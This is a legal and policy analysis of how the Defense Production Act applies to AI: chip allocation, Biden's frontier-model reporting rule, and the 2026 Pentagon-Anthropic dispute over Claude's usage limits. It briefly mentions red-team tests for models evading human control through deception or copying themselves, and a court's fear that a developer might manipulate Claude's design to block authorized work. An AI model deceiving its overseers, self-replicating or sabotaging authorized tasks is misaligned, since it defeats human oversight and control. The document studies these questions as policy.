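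In August 2026 the Department of Energy order *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) described authority over section 101(c) as split between Energy and Commerce. It called any request for allocation "an extraordinary request" that needed senior leaders' involvement, and warned officials about the effects of federal intervention in energy markets. A month later Trump's order on the energy powers ended this split. According to the text published by the White House, Interior, Commerce and Energy may now each use section 101(c) without the others. If a dispute between the departments over energy involves military operations or national defense infrastructure, it goes to the National Security Council as well as the National Energy Dominance Council.

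The Department of the Interior then needed its own rules. Its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) is an interim final rule scheduled for publication on December 4, 2026, which takes effect immediately and is then open for public comment for 60 days. It lets Interior place rated orders, help companies obtain scarce supplies and issue allocation orders, using procedures copied almost entirely from the Department of Energy. Interior justified the rule by citing the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 and its own control of large federal mineral holdings.

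Commerce still holds the priority and allocation powers over AI chips and cloud computing. But data centers also need gas, electricity and transformers, and three departments can now give orders for energy equipment priority. Any of the three could delay a new AI data center without having considered AI.

### A rated order for AI chips

An invented example shows how these rules would apply to AI. A cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips in data centers in Virginia and Texas. A frontier AI developer rents 55,000 of them for a 90-day training run, and hospitals, universities and start-ups rent another 30,000. A government laboratory uses 10,000 under an earlier DO order, and the remaining 5,000 are spare.

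The Pentagon sends the provider a DO order for 20,000 chips for 90 days, to run a military planning system. The provider usually charges $3 per chip per hour, so the bill is about $130 million. Its business is renting out chips, so it cannot claim that it does not supply the service. It has 15 working days to reply.

The provider will use its 5,000 spare chips first. The laboratory keeps its chips, because its order has the same rank and came earlier. Even a DX order would not affect them unless it called for more than 90,000 chips, the number the provider can free from its spare stock and its unrated customers. The remaining 15,000 chips must therefore come from the unrated customers, and the rules do not tell the provider how to divide the loss among them.

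| How the provider finds 15,000 chips | Chips the developer loses | Chips other customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| All from the developer | 15,000 (27%) | 0 |
| In proportion to use | About 9,700 (18%) | About 5,300 (18%) |
| All from other customers | 0 | 15,000 (50%) |

If the developer loses all 15,000 chips and its work slows in proportion, the training run finishes about 25 days late. Section 707 bars it from suing the provider for damages, so its best option is to rent chips elsewhere. If the provider would rather protect its largest customer, it could instead cut the hospitals' computing power by half.

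The result changes if the Pentagon sends the order to a developer that owns its chips. A developer that has 50,000 chips and has rented none to outsiders for two years may refuse, because it keeps the chips for its own use. If it had rented out 2,000 of them in that time, it would have to accept an order for up to 2,000.

After 90 days the Pentagon knows how many chips the provider could free up, what they cost and how its planning system performed. The provider must keep records of the transaction for three years and show them to Commerce on request, but those records do not describe what the developer was training, which the provider may not know. The government has not learned whether the new model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or whether the developer has tested for this. To find out, it would have to send the developer a separate demand under section 705.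 The order might also make the model less safe, since a developer short of chips chooses what to cut and could drop safety tests to keep its training run on schedule.

An allocation order could do more, because Commerce could use an allotment to cap the chips any developer devotes to one training run at 40,000, or a directive to forbid the run. This is the closest Title I comes to a power to stop AI development. To justify such an order, an administration would cite section 101(a), which lets the president allocate facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary to promote the national defense, and the act's coverage of critical infrastructure.

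Commerce's present rules do not support this use because they treat allocation as a remedy for shortages, and a dangerous model does not make chips scarce. Commerce could change the rules, but judges would decide for themselves whether Congress meant "allocate" to include banning a use because its result is dangerous. The history counts against that reading. Officials restricted copper in cars in 1951 and held back masks in 2020 because they wanted the goods used elsewhere, the copper in weapons and the masks in American hospitals.

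Section 101 and part 700 direct goods to a buyer but do not require anyone to judge whether those goods are safe. During the pandemic, the Food and Drug Administration made that judgment under other laws when it decided which vaccines the public could use. The government had put priority ratings on vaccine contracts before the trials were complete so that factories would be ready if the results were good, and the legal force of those ratings did not depend on the results.

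## The reporting rule for AI developers, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. Most of its more than 100 pages instruct federal agencies to write guidance, study risks and hire staff. But Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring private developers to report on their most powerful models, and it cited the Defense Production Act as the authority.

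### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order aims to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" (Federal Register, 2023), but it does not name the part of the act it relies on. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that the order had to be relying on section 705. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording.

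The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. Such a model was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The definition gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

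Developers had to provide information on an ongoing basis about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights (the finished parameters, which are what a thief would need to run the model), and how they protected them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find harmful behavior and weak points, and what the developer had done to meet its safety objectives

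Anyone who had or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

Companies had to start reporting after 90 days, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, but until NIST issued its guidance, they had to describe any they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

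Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for the part of section 4.2 that dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. That law requires a declared emergency, and he cited one declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Section 705 does not require an emergency, so he declared none for the developers' reporting duty.

### The first demands

BIS sent AI companies a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the Hoover Institution that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and give it the safety data for review.

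Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The survey could not give that assurance. Companies had committed to a set of categories for their tests, but the tests themselves had no common standard, so one developer's good result might have meant less than another's poor one. Section 4.2 also did not require companies to wait for the government before releasing a model. It set no deadline for sharing results before release, although Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the order as requiring this.

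Little is public about the survey. In July 2024 Bullock and colleagues found that Commerce had released no details beyond social media posts and Raimondo's remarks. BIS later gave the survey's date and said it had gone to companies that BIS identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* adds that the department collected responses from major developers and computing providers. In 2024 the reporter Aaron Holmes filed a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST, *AI disclosures*, for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had sent under section 4.2, but BIS treats survey answers as exempt from such requests.

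FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* seems to misread the announcement it quotes. The article says the survey found that the information was "vital" for making models safe and secure. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), used "vital" to describe the information a new rule would collect. It mentioned the "pilot survey" only as having preceded the proposed rule, and reported no findings from it.

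### The rule BIS proposed

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with regular reports. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have added section 702.7 to the regulations BIS uses for all its industrial base surveys.

The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Universities and nonprofit research centers counted as companies. A laboratory incorporated abroad did not have to report. An American developer might have avoided the rule by training a model through a subsidiary incorporated abroad, since a subsidiary is not a branch.

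A person or organization in this group had to notify BIS if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run using more than 10^26 computational operations, such as single additions or multiplications. The same applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

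The rule defined a cluster differently from Biden's order. The order's interim definition required a network speed of over 100 gigabits per second and machines in a single data center. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the new threshold as higher. That is true of the network speed, but BIS also dropped the single-data-center condition. If a company split 120,000 chips evenly between Virginia and Texas, and each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second, neither site would reach 10^20 operations per second. The company would have had no cluster to report under the order, but it might have had one under the rule if a fast enough network joined the sites.

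For models, the order counted the computing power used to train a model, while the rule counted the power used in a training run, so a developer could have argued that it trained one model in several runs, each below 10^26. BIS had a reasonable answer, since it defined a run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including both initial training and later fine-tuning.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS left these models out of the rule and promised a separate survey. A hundred of the chips in the example above could reach 10^23 operations in about 12 days, so BIS would have had to survey small companies and university laboratories as well as the largest developers.

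### The arithmetic of the thresholds

A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. A real training run takes longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and some of them fail.

| Cluster's peak speed (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 at full speed | At half speed | At a third of full speed |
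|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 11.6 days | 23 days | 35 days |
| 5 × 10^19 | 23 days | 46 days | 69 days |
| 10^19 | 116 days | 231 days | 347 days |

A cluster below the reporting threshold for clusters could therefore still train a model above the threshold for models, given enough time. The developer in the earlier example of a rated order rented 55,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the developer's share of the cluster falls short of 10^20 operations per second, but the training run could use up to 4.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer would have had to report the run unless the chips averaged less than about a quarter of their full speed.

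These figures depend on how a company counts. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, which a company could count as one operation or two. BIS specified two. Otherwise, a developer could have brought a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations under the threshold by halving its count. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, wanted BIS to settle other differences in method too, and recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already agreed on.

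BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them large technology companies. It said the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The range is wide for an agency that had sent a compulsory survey on the subject eight months earlier, though BIS may have kept it vague to protect the companies that answered.

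### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to cover activities planned for the next six months. The first email had to identify only the activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for more time on those. If a company had nothing new to report after reporting an activity, it had to say so each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

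The government would have had months of notice of a training run planned well ahead, but none of a run that a company decided on just after one reporting deadline and finished before the next. A developer that decided on April 16 to train a model on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, and ran it at a third of full speed, would have finished around May 21. Its first notice to BIS would have been due on July 15. If BIS had sent questions that day, the answers would have been due on August 14, when the model could already have been on sale for almost three months.

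Under the rule, BIS had to ask about the order's three subjects: training, model weights and red-team results. The rule's list also had a fourth category, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities or risks that raise national security concerns. BIS attributed this category to the order, but section 4.2 lists only the first three. The rule's list leaves out the location and computing power of clusters, which section 4.2 told Commerce to collect. To ask about them, BIS would have had to rely on a provision that let it go beyond the listed topics, which said its questions "may not be limited to" them.

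BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. For 15 companies that is about 330 hours each, compared with 12 to 16 hours for one of its chip surveys. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* noted that the rule would not have let BIS require a company to take any particular safety measure. A developer could have reported that its model gave useful help to someone making a pathogen and released the model the next day without breaking the rule.

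### A defense reason for each safety question

BIS had to explain why the national defense required this information, and it began with military supply. Manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software, and foundation models could make those products better. BIS therefore called it essential that "the defense industrial base is able to integrate dual-use foundation models". The government had to be ready to ensure that American models were available to defense companies, so it needed to know who was building them.

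BIS then gave a defense reason for each kind of safety information:

| What BIS wanted to know | Why it said the national defense required this |
|---|---|
| Who is building models and clusters, and of what kind | The government might need to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| How developers train models to respond and test their reliability | An unreliable model in a military product could cause accidents and deaths |
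| How developers protect models from attack | The military cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate |
| What red-team tests found on biological weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication | Foreign adversaries or non-state groups could use these capabilities, and defense companies might need investment to counter them |

The first three reasons treat AI models as something the armed forces will use. Only the last concerns what other people might do with a model, which had been the main worry when Buchanan spoke in January. The questions hardly changed, and a developer would have reported the same red-team results under either explanation. But the explanation affects what the government can do with the answers. If a test found that a chatbot helped with a biological weapon, BIS proposed to use that finding to decide whether the defense industry needed investment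 or whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate, but not to stop the chatbot's release.

The announcement put more weight on safety, describing strict standards for reliability, resistance to cyberattack and a limited risk of misuse as "imperative for maintaining national defense". Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long history of surveying the defense industrial base.

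### What the commenters wanted

BIS gave the public until October 11, 2024, to comment. According to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted a standing duty to report. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely for the purpose stated in the order. That request would have eliminated the rule's fourth category and the open-ended questions.

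The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and proposed annual reports. Annual reports would have made the timing problem much worse, because a developer could start training a model after one deadline and release it months before the next.

Groups concerned with AI risk wanted a broader rule. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed fuller reporting on red-team tests and safety practices, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also asked for a way for staff and outside parties to report voluntarily. Both groups had found a real weakness, since BIS would have depended on each company's own account, and neither the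 order nor the rule gave employees a way to tell BIS that their company had left out a bad test result.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, opposed the reporting rule altogether, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute that the government should not use in normal times for purposes unconnected to defense production.

### Could section 705 support a standing report?

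The sentence that Congress added to section 705 in 2003 covers "industry studies". BIS put the reporting rule in that category by calling it "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". But past assessments, including the one BIS made of the AI sector in 1994, were one-time studies that ended in a document. Bullock and colleagues, who defend the rule, concede that an indefinite duty to report is unusual.

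They also cite President George H. W. Bush, who complained when he renewed the act in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, and the sentence Congress added in 2003 makes it weaker evidence.

The rule's defenders have a better argument in the general power of Section 705 than in the word "study". The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation" and require "reports and the keeping of such records", which is ordinary language for a recurring duty. It then adds that this power *includes* industry studies, so studies are only one example of it. As Bullock argues, nothing in the act forbids a continuing survey. A government that relies on the general power still has to show that the reports are necessary or appropriate to administer the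 act, but it does not have to call them a study.

The open-ended questions are harder to defend, because section 705 calls for a defined scope and purpose. BIS proposed to collect reports indefinitely and reserved the right to ask about unlisted topics. Bullock saw this flexibility as a strength, because officials could change their questions as models changed. But a company that received a question far from the listed topics could have argued that nobody had defined the scope of the inquiry in advance. BIS could have met this objection by publishing each new set of questions along with their purpose.

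### Does a safety test serve the national defense?

The National Taxpayers Union argued that AI, unlike missile parts or ventilators, had "an incredibly limited provable nexus" to national defense. It called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" and said it would make the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI, violate developers' privacy and property rights, and put sensitive data at risk. It wanted Congress to require timely congressional approval for new interpretations of the act.

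The claim that the rule lacked a link to defense was weak in 2023, when manufacturers were already putting AI into military equipment, and it is weaker now that the Pentagon has threatened to use the act to obtain a model. The charge of licensing does not fit the rule, which did not require anyone's permission, but it has some basis as a prediction. Mayer Brown expected the reports to give BIS information that might justify further licensing controls, like those it already placed on AI chips and other technology. Any new controls would have needed a legal basis other than section 705.

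Another objection is that AI matters to defense but AI safety does not. Critics argued that the Defense Production Act "is about production" and not restriction. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as molding a component. They cite a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17, an Air Force transport plane, that devoted more than ten pages to the suppliers' spending on physical and cyber security. The example supports asking how a developer guards its model weights. It gives less support to asking what a model could do to the public, because the C-17 study covered threats to the suppliers, while a red-team test examines threats from the product.

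The most detailed case against the order came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepted that section 705 is broad but argued that the words "necessary or appropriate" limit it to the act's purposes, which she identified as making critical goods available for national defense. Earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages, but she wrote that AI was not scarce, since the industry had taken in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. In her view, Biden was collecting knowledge to prepare for future regulation and relied on vague worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs.

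Part of this argument is mistaken. Bias, fraud and jobs appear in other parts of the order, while section 4.2, the part that invokes the act, mentions national defense and critical infrastructure. Scarcity is a condition for controlling the civilian market under Title I, but not for using section 705. Her point about purpose is stronger. Buchanan's remarks make it hard to conclude that the White House wanted the test results in order to keep the armed forces supplied.

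Mehra proposed a test drawn from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. Although the law was broadly worded, the court required a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes. Her test for the Defense Production Act would require a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defense need.

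BIS's questions about reliability and cybersecurity would meet much of that test, because BIS had tied them to products the armed forces buy. Questions about biological weapons and hacking would meet it if the government named the adversaries it feared and the systems at risk. A question about whether a model could copy itself is further from meeting it, though BIS could say that a program spreading uncontrollably threatens the computer networks that critical infrastructure depends on. The definition of national defense includes protecting that infrastructure, so the rule could serve more than the military.

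Mehra suggested that the president could lawfully require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter adversaries' attacks. That requirement goes further than Biden's order, and Section 705 does not give the government the power to impose it.

### The major questions doctrine

Mehra also thought courts might find the order economically or politically significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. She admitted that no dollar figures were readily available but argued that companies would have to hire specialists and might delay products. As a sign of political significance, she noted that 45 states considered 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80.

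BIS's estimate of the reporting burden is too small to support the economic argument. At $1,000 an hour, the estimated 5,000 hours would cost $5 million a year, one ten-thousandth of the $50 billion that Ward inferred as a rough threshold. BIS may have underestimated the work, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the cost to reach that threshold. A company that only has to report can also release its product while it writes its answers.

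The rule's political weight is more arguable. AI regulation is a large subject, but the doctrine concerns the power an agency claims, and BIS claimed only the power to ask a few companies questions, which Congress had explicitly granted. James Baker, a former federal judge who studied the act's uses for AI in 2021, predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government applied section 705 to AI companies, but he also called the section "clearly written" and its authority strong. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle if an administration tried to use the reports as the first step in a system of approvals under the same act.

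Mehra thought courts would probably defer to an order from President Trump requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if he presented it as a defense against foreign adversaries. So she objected more to Biden's reasons for compulsory reporting than to the reporting itself.

Nobody was likely to test these arguments in court. Bullock pointed out that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the developers that had to report, and none of them opposed the basic idea. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. He expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule, and thought the requirement was "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. He valued it mainly because officials would learn what to ask and how to interpret the answers, which he saw as preparation for any more ambitious regulation.

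### Revocation

Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the order. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he did so by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Mehra had suggested that Trump rewrite the reporting duty to focus on foreign threats, but Trump revoked Biden's entire order. The duty in section 4.2 had lasted less than 15 months, and no court had ruled on it.

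BIS appears never to have issued a final version of the proposed rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS took more than seven months to go from the survey to the proposal, which left 101 days between the close of comments and the inauguration.

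Finalizing the rule sooner would have helped preserve oversight, but only a little. A president cannot cancel a final regulation by executive order alone, as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* notes, and the agency would have had to go through public notice and comment again to repeal it. Developers could therefore have remained legally required to email BIS every quarter for another year or two. But they had to provide details only when BIS asked questions, and if BIS had lost interest, it could have stopped asking or stopped checking the answers.

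BIS does not appear to have published any findings from the January 2024 survey, even in the aggregate form it used for chips. Trump's revocation did not change section 705, which still protects the confidentiality of companies' answers, or the 2012 delegation that lets Commerce use it. BIS can therefore send AI developers another survey without a new executive order while the act is in force.

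## The Pentagon's threat to use the act against Anthropic in 2026

Biden's reporting order used the Defense Production Act to ask AI developers what their models could do. Thirteen months after Trump revoked it, his Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. The government never issued an order under the act. It blacklisted the company instead, and the lawsuits that followed concern the blacklisting.

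### The contract and its two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the relationship is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), written after Anthropic sued. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

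Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker safeguards. They record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and they cannot interrupt any activity. Its usage policy was also looser and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

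Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, during these negotiations, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

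### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. According to Anthropic's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses.

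Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. He would also cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic had three days to respond, while Commerce's rules normally give a company 10 or 15 working days to answer a rated order under the act.

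Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each limit. He wrote that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets without a human. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was mostly political. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this capability.

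Amodei also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. This somewhat overstates the conflict, since Hegseth presented the threats as alternatives and a buyer can need a product while distrusting its maker. But each threat weakened the case for the other, because a government that fears sabotage has little reason to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it. Lin later counted the Defense Production Act threat against the government, writing that applying the act would have meant that Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

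### What the government did

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He warned that if the company did not help during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences. He did not name a law. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

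Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) describes two separate designations, one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to CGTN (2026), the government had never before publicly given an American company this label. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defense companies.

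Hegseth's announcement also stated that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. A rated order could plausibly have compelled this, since Anthropic would have been supplying a product it already sold on terms it already accepted. The Pentagon did not need such an order, because Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took.

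The rest of the government soon stopped treating the company as a danger. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Amodei discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. The official was responding to comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department holds the Title I powers over software.

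### Two courts, two answers

On March 9 Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair process and misused section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael's four-page memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government's lawyers shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no basis for believing it would. She left the Pentagon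 free to buy its AI elsewhere.

Anthropic argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump's order to all agencies violated the separation of powers. Lin rejected this claim because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and a claim that he exceeded his authority under a statute does not count as a constitutional claim. A company fighting an order under the Defense Production Act would therefore do better to sue the officials who carried it out and argue about the wording of Title I.

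The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, refusing on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government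 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can remain in effect, but the judges interpreted much the same record in opposite ways. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks that record makes a rehearing likely. The case was still open in mid-November.

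### What Hegseth could have ordered

The day after the ultimatum, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published a careful analysis of what the act would have allowed. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his analysis concedes a good deal to the Pentagon.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguished Hegseth's threat from Biden's reporting duty. He thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and he called the move from asking companies questions to giving them orders "an enormous escalation". Biden's use of the act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but it did not make every demand on an AI company lawful.

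Agencies constantly use Title I to have their orders filled first, including orders for software. Courts have hardly examined the title's powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate goods and services. James Baker, a former judge who studied the act's uses for AI, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

For any demand, Rozenshtein asks whether the act lets the government compel a company to supply something it does not make, and whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

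The act's categories fit software fairly well, despite the act's age. It defines materials to include products, along with technical information and services ancillary to their use. A copy of a model that runs on the Pentagon's own systems looks like a product, while a model that customers reach over a network looks more like a service. The act's definition of services covers work needed to develop, deliver or use a critical technology item, and the president can decide which technologies are critical. Anthropic would probably have lost an argument that Claude was neither a product nor a service.

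Hegseth would have needed the Commerce Department or the president to carry out the most coercive versions of his threat. Commerce holds the allocation power over software, and a company keeps its right to refuse a rated order unless Commerce directs otherwise.

### The existing model, delivered first

Under the mildest demand, Anthropic would have had to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, with the same Claude they all receive. Rozenshtein thinks the power to require this is well established and raises no serious legal question. The Pentagon could also apply a priority rating to Anthropic indirectly, through the contractors that supply it with Claude.

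Priority helps a buyer less with a model than with steel. Copying a model for one customer doesn't reduce the supply for others, so priority helps only when something else is scarce, such as the chips that run the model or the engineers who install it on classified networks. The Pentagon did not complain of delays. A rated order of this kind would also have left the two limits in place, because a buyer has to meet the seller's regular terms.

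Constitutional objections to this demand are weak, because the Pentagon would have paid for the work and the company would not have had to say or build anything new.

### The same model without the limits

A second possible demand was for the same model without the contractual limits, which fits what Hegseth said on February 24. Rozenshtein considered this demand the most likely and expected the legal fight to depend on how each side described the product.

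The government would argue that Claude without the limits is the same product, because the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract changes. Lin's later findings support this argument, since she described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" with no technical effect.

Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service it sells and that it has never sold the military a version without them. It could then refuse a rated order on the grounds that it does not supply the item and that the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government could reply that Anthropic's terms were hardly established, because it wrote a special policy for the Pentagon and then gave up most of that policy in negotiations. But every version of the terms included the two limits, and on this narrow point Anthropic seems to have the better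 argument. Even so, Commerce could direct the company to accept the order.

The grounds for refusal do not include a supplier's moral objections or the danger of the buyer's intended use. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in a weapon has to describe the problem as a dispute over sales terms or a request for a product it does not offer.

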